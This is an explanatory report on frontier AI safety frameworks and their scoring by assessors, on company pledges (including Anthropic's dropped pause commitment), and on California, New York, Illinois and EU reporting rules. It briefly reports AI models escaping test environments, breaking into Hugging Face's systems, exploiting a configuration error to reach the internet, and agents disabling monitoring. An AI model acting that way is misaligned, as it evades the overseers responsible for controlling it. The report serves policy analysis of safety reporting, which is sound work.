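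The number of documents has grown since, apparently without an increase in the number of companies. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules, but kept its Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader comparing OpenAI with a rival has to decide which one to use.

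### Shared headings and different promises

By December 2025, the twelve frameworks covered many of the same topics. METR found that all twelve addressed safeguards for released models, accountability and policy updates, and that nine included capability thresholds. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. Only seven discussed how to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, and a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look safe.

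METR recorded whether each framework covered a subject, not how strict its text was. The twelve frameworks also differ in the dangers they address. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, but leaves out biological weapons, which dominate most of the others.

The companies that do cover biological weapons define their thresholds differently. The table compares the lower of each company's two thresholds for Anthropic and OpenAI with Google DeepMind's threshold, as given in METR's December edition.

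| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background | Novices with a basic relevant background | Groups with low to medium resources |
| Type of weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Known biological or chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear |
| How much help counts | "Significant" help | "Meaningful" help | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
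| Compared with | No baseline in the threshold itself | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

In their thresholds, Anthropic and OpenAI define the people they worry about by skill, while Google DeepMind defines them by resources. A rich group of amateurs could therefore fall under Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds but not Google DeepMind's, and a poor group of experts could fall only under Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind also considers how much harm to expect, which depends on how many people would try as well as on what the model can do. Microsoft sorts models into four levels of risk, and Meta asks whether a model would uniquely enable one of several attack scenarios.

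Frontier AI developers use the same heading for questions that are only loosely related, whereas the cement companies of the 1990s at least agreed that they were measuring carbon dioxide.

### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed attempt to compare the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings:

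- *Identification*: which risks the company looks for, including ones nobody has listed yet
- *Analysis*: how much risk it will accept, and which measures would show that it had reached the limit
- *Treatment*: what safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work
- *Governance*: who decides, who can object and who audits

A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where its text could hardly be improved. Definite commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. All 780 scores have published reasons.

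| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
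| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of every company combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row is the score a company would get if it copied the best text any of the twelve had written on each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 75% and 10% while another scored 25% and 50%. Their averages would be 42.5% and 37.5%, but a company that copied the first company's text on the first criterion and the second company's text on the second would average 62.5%.

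On the real criteria, this company would score 54%, three times the median, without inventing any new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where few companies have copied the good examples that exist. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for describing a senior officer responsible for risk, but the median was 0%. Seven companies said nothing about internal audit.

Copying one another would help companies much less with analysis, where even their best practices combined scored only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Hardly any had a process for finding dangers outside the familiar categories. The safeguards they described against losing control of a model were mostly research still to be done.

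Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promised, against an aspirational benchmark based on industries that have had decades to develop their practices. The 18% is therefore not a safety score, and a careful company with a brief policy would score lower than a careless one with a well-drafted policy. They also gave credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company could earn points for a threshold set far too high. The 54% combines promises from companies with different models and budgets, and nobody knows whether a single company would accept them all.

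Readers also have reason to be cautious about the ranking. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi company that came third. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. xAI's result depends even more on what assessors measure. SaferAI gave xAI's framework 16%, while Mamirov and colleagues, who had language models check how complete companies' public documentation was, put xAI among the leaders at about 80%.

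### Late reports and a withdrawn pledge

A company's published commitment is useful to outsiders only if the company keeps it or says when it has changed it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. An earlier draft of that framework had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

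According to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site and not a strong source, OpenAI removed a provision from its framework in April 2025 without listing the change in its log. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. Without one, they note, outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm is making a sensible correction or backing away from its commitments.

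Anthropic changed its policy openly in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions, the company had committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February, dropped that commitment.

The first of Anthropic's three reasons was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

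Second, governments had done less than Anthropic expected. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but an uncertain result inside one company makes a weak case for action. Lastly, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

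An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the models are with safeguards in place. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

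Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise Anthropic couldn't keep. The complaint is serious because the pledge mattered most in the situation Anthropic cites for dropping it. A company that promises to stop only when its rivals stop has promised very little, and if every company makes that promise, none of them has to stop first.

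Anthropic makes one reasonable argument, which is that it could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but this would have defeated the purpose. Readers are better off knowing that a company has dropped a promise than believing in one it has quietly made meaningless. They may also learn more from the Risk Reports than they did from the old policy. But a report on danger can't replace a commitment to act on it, and the company still decides how to respond to what it finds.

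### The mid-2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. METR had counted all four among the eight companies that set conditions for halting development. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

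The Institute campaigns on extreme risks from technology. For the index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators, and asked seven outside experts to grade it. An average of 4.0 would have been an A.

| Company | Average | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- |
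| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The reviewers, much like SaferAI, complained that frameworks contain few numerical thresholds, provide for little independent oversight and do not make clear who can stop a release. The two assessments were not fully independent, because the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this part of the index, though the reviewers did their own grading. Z.ai and Alibaba have not published frameworks but each got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

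The index also rewards some things the Institute has an interest in. One indicator records whether a company answered the Institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Each is a small part of the total, and the reviewers could weight them as they liked. More fundamentally, the Institute could not verify what companies said about themselves, so it had to assume their official reports were true.

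### OpenAI's pauses and incident reports

Soon after the index appeared, OpenAI disclosed safety findings about unreleased models, though its weakened pledge no longer clearly required this. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cyber test in July, in an incident involving Hugging Face. It also reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's framework. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began to rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face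 breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% extra computing.

OpenAI's slowdown is some of the better evidence that a capability threshold can affect what a company does. Its framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI cited that level when it slowed down. But it had also just had an embarrassing breach and might have paused without any framework. Either way, the episode supports SaferAI's warning that a policy's text is a poor guide to conduct, since OpenAI did more than an outsider would have predicted.

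OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November, with a fuller account of how the company handles a model in research, in use by its own staff and after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the main points:

- OpenAI trains models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their test environments.
- It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.
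- It held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards.
- Before employees can use a new model with the internet and company systems, it tests how the model behaves and whether monitors catch unsafe actions.

Outsiders would probably not have learned about the pauses or the delayed model from a system card, because developers publish a card when they release something. The new tests before internal use also address a criticism in the July index, which noted that outside testing of an OpenAI model had finished only after the company had used the model broadly for a period. The breach is a more likely reason for the new tests than the index.

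OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes another type of pre-release document. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

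OpenAI still decides whether to report its safety incidents. In September it disclosed six and introduced a process for staff to report more (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Under the process set out in November, employees can propose an incident for publication, and disagreements go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. According to the July index, the company's leadership can overrule that group.

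EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI on the day the company published its account, alleging at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments. The state has not yet proved this, and it may be counting events that OpenAI would not call safety incidents. Because the companies' voluntary reports have no shared definition of an incident, an outsider can't tell how much of the difference between OpenAI's six and the state's 80 comes from what OpenAI left out and how much from what each side counted.

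## How laws took over the AI companies' own formats

The California Legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025. In the law's opening findings, it said that the major AI developers had "voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It added that some developers did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting should be mandatory, standardised and objective.

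SB 53 made reporting mandatory but did much less to standardise it. According to a briefing for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaped control.

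### Where the duties came from

Most of the duties in SB 53 resemble something at least a few companies already did. The law defines "large" developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Voluntary forerunner |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework on ten set topics, review it yearly and comply with it | Large developers | The safety frameworks that companies have published since 2023 |
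| Publish a transparency report no later than a model's release | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments and outside testing | System cards and model cards |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | Promises in a few frameworks to assess models before internal use |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | All frontier developers | Occasional company posts, with no common practice |
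| Do not punish safety staff who report serious dangers | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous channel | Some companies' internal policies for raising concerns |

The first two duties follow the companies' own documents most closely. A developer can meet the second by putting the required facts in its system card, so it can keep its format. But a late card, like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be illegal if the law covered the model. Google might have replied that it released an "experimental" model mainly for evaluation, which the law does not count as deployment.

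Legislators had less to copy for the other three duties, and they narrowed all three before the final vote. According to the committee, they limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal use confidential. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect penalties.

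### Enforcing a promise that the company wrote

A large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework, so it has a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises that outside testers will spend 30 days attacking a model's safeguards before release, and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both stop after 20 days, the first has broken the law and could owe up to $1 million, while the second probably has not broken it. A lawyer reviewing the first company's next framework would therefore want to replace "30 days" with "appropriate".

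Before 2026, companies could impress outsiders with precise promises at less risk. Assessors such as SaferAI gave more credit for definite commitments, and a company that broke one risked only its reputation. The new fine is small, at most 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, so the prospect of a public lawsuit may influence how companies word their commitments more than the fine does. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* asks whether the reports will contain meaningful information or drift towards boilerplate.

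Companies can also keep a legal framework alongside an older safety framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. If only the legal framework counts under SB 53, a company can put its more ambitious promises in the older one, where breaking them carries no specific penalty. The older framework still carries some legal risk, because SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

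A company can also change a promise before breaking it. SB 53 requires the company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. That rule would have required OpenAI to disclose the unlisted change it reportedly made to its framework in April 2025, but it would not have stopped xAI from dropping the draft thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded.

### The case for codifying practice

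Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) made the main argument for such a law two months before California passed one. Anthropic proposed requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and a system card, and making it illegal to lie about compliance. The framework would be "akin to" its own Responsible Scaling Policy and its rivals' equivalents. Anthropic argued that a law would standardise these practices and ensure that the disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful".

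Anthropic stood to benefit from a law based on what it already published, since complying would cost its less open rivals more. The argument for requiring disclosure is still good, because a company is most tempted to stop publishing when its results look worst, which is when outsiders most need them. But while SB 53 requires companies to keep publishing their safety frameworks, it lets them drop promises from them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development less than two months after the law took effect, and SB 53 only required it to publish the new version and explain the change.

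Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that companies end up writing their own rules. Under SB 53, a developer could say that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law also does not require a developer to reduce a serious danger it discovers in a model already in use.

Anthropic argued in 2025 that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods become outdated within months. This argument is persuasive for tests but less so for matters such as who can stop a release or whether an outsider checks the company's claims, because these do not change every few months.

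SB 53 may also be hard to keep up to date. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers, though not set minimum standards for frameworks. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that these take effect only if the Legislature adopts them. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks California can probably amend the law when necessary, since it passes hundreds of bills a year. The group worries more about Congress copying SB 53 into a federal law that could take years to change.

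### New York and Illinois

New York first passed a stricter law than California's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original RAISE Act banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's law.

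The New York State Senate's new text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. It lists the same ten topics for a framework but requires companies to describe them "in detail", which could make a vague framework harder to defend. The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

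Illinois copied the same template in July 2026 and added an audit requirement. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the company or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

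The auditor mainly reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, stresses that this means compliance with the company's own standards. A weak framework could therefore pass. Audits might even make vague wording more attractive, although an auditor who has to sign a statement that testing was "appropriate" may insist on knowing what the word means. The first version of New York's bill also required audits, but the legislature removed the requirement after negotiations that, according to the Center, industry heavily influenced. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill.

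### The EU's Code and the OECD's questionnaire

The European Union prescribes more of the content. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still comply with the Act in another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

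The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and says what it will do at each tier. The company chooses where the tiers begin, but a threshold such as "significantly help" would be hard to defend as measurable.

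California requires more openness than Europe. According to Brookings, companies must publish their frameworks under SB 53, whereas in Europe they submit them privately to regulators. The Code calls for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process is the weakest of the five regimes. The G7 governments began the process in 2023, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched the framework in February 2025 as a questionnaire about how companies manage AI risks. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including some far from the forefront of AI development. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them.

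| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 | Binding from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Voluntary since February 2025 |
| Content | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | Measurable tiers for four named risks | Answers to set questions |
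| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None |
| Outside check | None | None | Annual audit | Outside model evaluations, with exceptions | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if higher, under the AI Act | None |

Lawyers disagree about whether the American laws are converging. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging from one "core regulatory template", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". For now the first description seems more accurate, because the California, New York and Illinois laws define an incident in nearly identical words, although their deadlines differ. A developer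 that learns of an incident on 1 March 2027 will have until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois and until 16 March to tell California, but it can write one report and send it to all three states by 4 March.

Requirements are more likely to diverge later, because New York's law gives its regulator power to make rules, while California's gives no such power over frameworks. A May 2026 bill (New York State Senate, 2026) would go further and require New York's regulator to set minimum standards for frameworks. That would address the complaint that companies write their own rules, but it would also make New York's frameworks different from everyone else's.

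### The dispute over federal pre-emption

A federal law could replace the state laws, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the order's objection to "50 discordant State ones". The order cannot repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

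The case for one national rule is that a company releases the same model in every state and gains nothing from writing several reports about it. State legislators evidently see the appeal of uniform rules, because California and Illinois have both barred their cities and counties from regulating in this area. The case against is that Congress has not yet written a rule to replace the state laws. Pre-empting those laws without a replacement would return companies to voluntary reporting, while a weak national rule would prevent states from setting stricter requirements.

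The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California can let a company follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, though not on frameworks. In Illinois, a federal rule can replace the whole Act, but only if it also requires independent audits.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company said that the wording of this provision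 was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Even a limited power to block a model goes beyond anything in SB 53. Whether the exchange would be worthwhile depends largely on which state laws the final wording would override, and above all on whether it would end the Illinois audits.

Courts could also narrow the state laws. The November ruling on California's climate laws accepted a duty to report measured emissions but not one to predict climate risks. A summary of catastrophic risk assessments involves both measurement and prediction, so a company could use the ruling to support a free-speech challenge to SB 53.

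### What the first year has shown

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident triggered none of the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI itself revealed it.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories, helps explain why. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A third category covers harm on the catastrophic scale. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that hurts nobody can easily fall outside all four, partly because legislators narrowed the categories to require actual harm. By contrast, the EU Code's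 list of reportable incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but not agents that disable monitoring inside the company that built them, which OpenAI said in October it had also found.

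The second test was whether OpenAI had kept a promise. Its Frontier Governance Framework says the company will assess each new model for the same four risks as the EU Code and give it a tier from one to three for each risk. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no mention of the tiers in the models' system cards. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control.

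If the allegation is right, the omission could break two duties, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework and to summarise the resulting assessments. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, in which case only the second duty would be at issue. Either way, the case shows how the regimes can reinforce each other. OpenAI uses the same framework for Europe and California, so a rating system that fits the European Code became a promise that California can enforce. The case also shows other companies that specific promises can create legal risk.

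The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, after a subpoena in September, relying mainly on laws other than SB 53. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page. A violation of SB 53 could still support the state's case, since the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice.

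California says that its count of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's admissions to investigators, and that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

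SB 53 provides only for fines, but under the older laws the state can also ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The penalty for unfair competition is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 80 violations by the two OpenAI defendants would come to $400,000, though a court might count the violations differently. Four advocacy groups also used the unfair competition law in November, when they sought court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They could not have sued under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can enforce it.

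California does not seem to have announced any fines under SB 53. Outsiders also cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and must publish its first anonymised summary of them after 1 January 2027.

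## Which conditions for convergence frontier AI meets

California, New York and Illinois oblige large developers to publish safety frameworks but let them choose their own tests and thresholds. Comparable reports will therefore need either an agreement among the developers or a stricter law. The emissions, sustainability and software cases suggest seven conditions that help companies converge on one format:

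1. Companies can count what they report in a common unit.
2. Both companies and critics trust the convenor.
3. Companies expect a law.
4. An intermediary demands reports.
5. Joining costs little.
6. Someone checks the reports or penalises companies that break the rules.
7. The subject changes more slowly than the standard.

### Two failures as a test

This list of conditions comes mostly from successful standards, and failed standards may have met the same conditions. Two failures that help to test the list are the UN Environment Programme's emissions calculator, which few companies adopted, and the 2002 draft on disclosing software flaws, which its authors withdrew from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) after about a month.

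| Condition | Greenhouse Gas Protocol | 90-day deadline | UNEP calculator | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit | Tonnes | Days | Tonnes | Days |
| Trusted convenor | WRI and WBCSD together | None | UNEP alone | Reviewers thought the IETF was the wrong body |
| Expected law | Yes | No | Yes, in the same years | Little sign of one |
| Intermediary | Registries, the EPA and later CDP | None | None | None |
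| Low cost of joining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though people disputed the 30 days |
| Check or sanction | Weak | Publication of the flaw | None | None |
| Slow-moving subject | Yes | Yes, until AI sped up the search for flaws | Yes | Yes |

Both failed efforts had a common unit, were easy to join and covered a subject that changes slowly, so those advantages are not enough for convergence, though they may still be necessary. The Global Reporting Initiative had no common unit, and its reports were hard to compare even after large companies had accepted them. But Project Zero's deadline spread without a trusted convenor or the expectation of a law.

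Of the four cases, only the two successes had someone who could put firms at a disadvantage for staying out. Registries and investors asked companies for emissions inventories, and Project Zero published the flaws of vendors that missed its deadline. An intermediary or a sanction therefore seems to matter more than the other conditions. But four cases are too few to isolate the effects of seven conditions, so many other explanations remain possible.

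### Counting tests when nobody can count danger

Frontier AI does not meet the first condition, a common unit. Nobody knows how to convert a model's score on a biology test into the chance that someone will build a weapon. The companies' thresholds use words such as "significant" and "meaningful" instead.

The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says AI has "no common measuring stick". It proposes that, within six months, US agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own required safeguards. These levels would be based on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. The comparison is only partly helpful because a model's measured abilities depend on who tests it and how hard they try, whereas an inspector can measure how much radioactive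 material a building holds.

A standard can still measure something other than danger. Project Zero's disclosure deadline, for example, measures days rather than how harmful a flaw is. Developers could likewise agree to report the same facts about how they ran a test, even if they disagree about what the result means.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist of this kind for tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. The checklist has 28 items in six groups:

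| Group | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The ability and threat that the test concerns; which results would show that the model has or lacks the ability; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; their type and scoring; how the testers wrote and checked the grading criteria. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed. For automatic grading: which model did it, how, and whether anyone compared its grades with other graders' |
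| Drawing out abilities (3) | The exact model version; which safeguards were on and how the testers adapted to them; the techniques they used |
| Model performance (3) | Typical or best scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Comparison (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored, and how the testers got their best work from them. If not: why not, and what the report compares the model with instead |
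| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have disproved it; predictions for the near future; how long staff had to interpret the results before release; any notable disagreements |

Some items are alternatives, so a typical test needs 22 or 23 answers. An assessor gives each a full point, half a point or nothing.

The item on what a result would show is the most useful, because it makes a developer commit to an interpretation. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them, and more testing would be needed. Readers can then check whether the developer changed its interpretation after a bad result.

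STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test or a dangerous model. The first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It does not fully cover trials that measure how much a model helps real people, although these may provide better evidence.

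*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of test results on any subject. The system collects published scores and traces each one to the exact test behind it. For instance, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on one part of a 500-question version of that benchmark. The card shows whether an outsider could repeat the test, how fully the test's makers have documented it, who reported the score, and whether scores reported by others agree with it. It gives no grades, and developers do not have to fill in every field.

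Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Among 181 groups of results from several organisations, 52% contained results that differed by more than the 5% margin the cards allow.

The collection includes many ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics, so these figures are not specific to dangerous-capability tests. A missing setting may also make little difference to the score. The comparison between developers and outsiders is more worrying. In the 180 cases where both had reported a result, outsiders disclosed 17% of the basic settings on average and developers disclosed none.

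### Bodies that could write the standard

No convenor yet has the trust of both developers and critics. The best-established candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes an agreement the members signed in March 2025. They share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and evidence of dangerous abilities. A company that receives this information may use it only for safety and security.

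Sharing information privately through the Frontier Model Forum helps members fix problems that they would be unwise to publish. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" from the first year but does not name any, so outsiders cannot check the claim, and no campaign groups are members. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol avoided this problem by pairing a business association with an environmental group.

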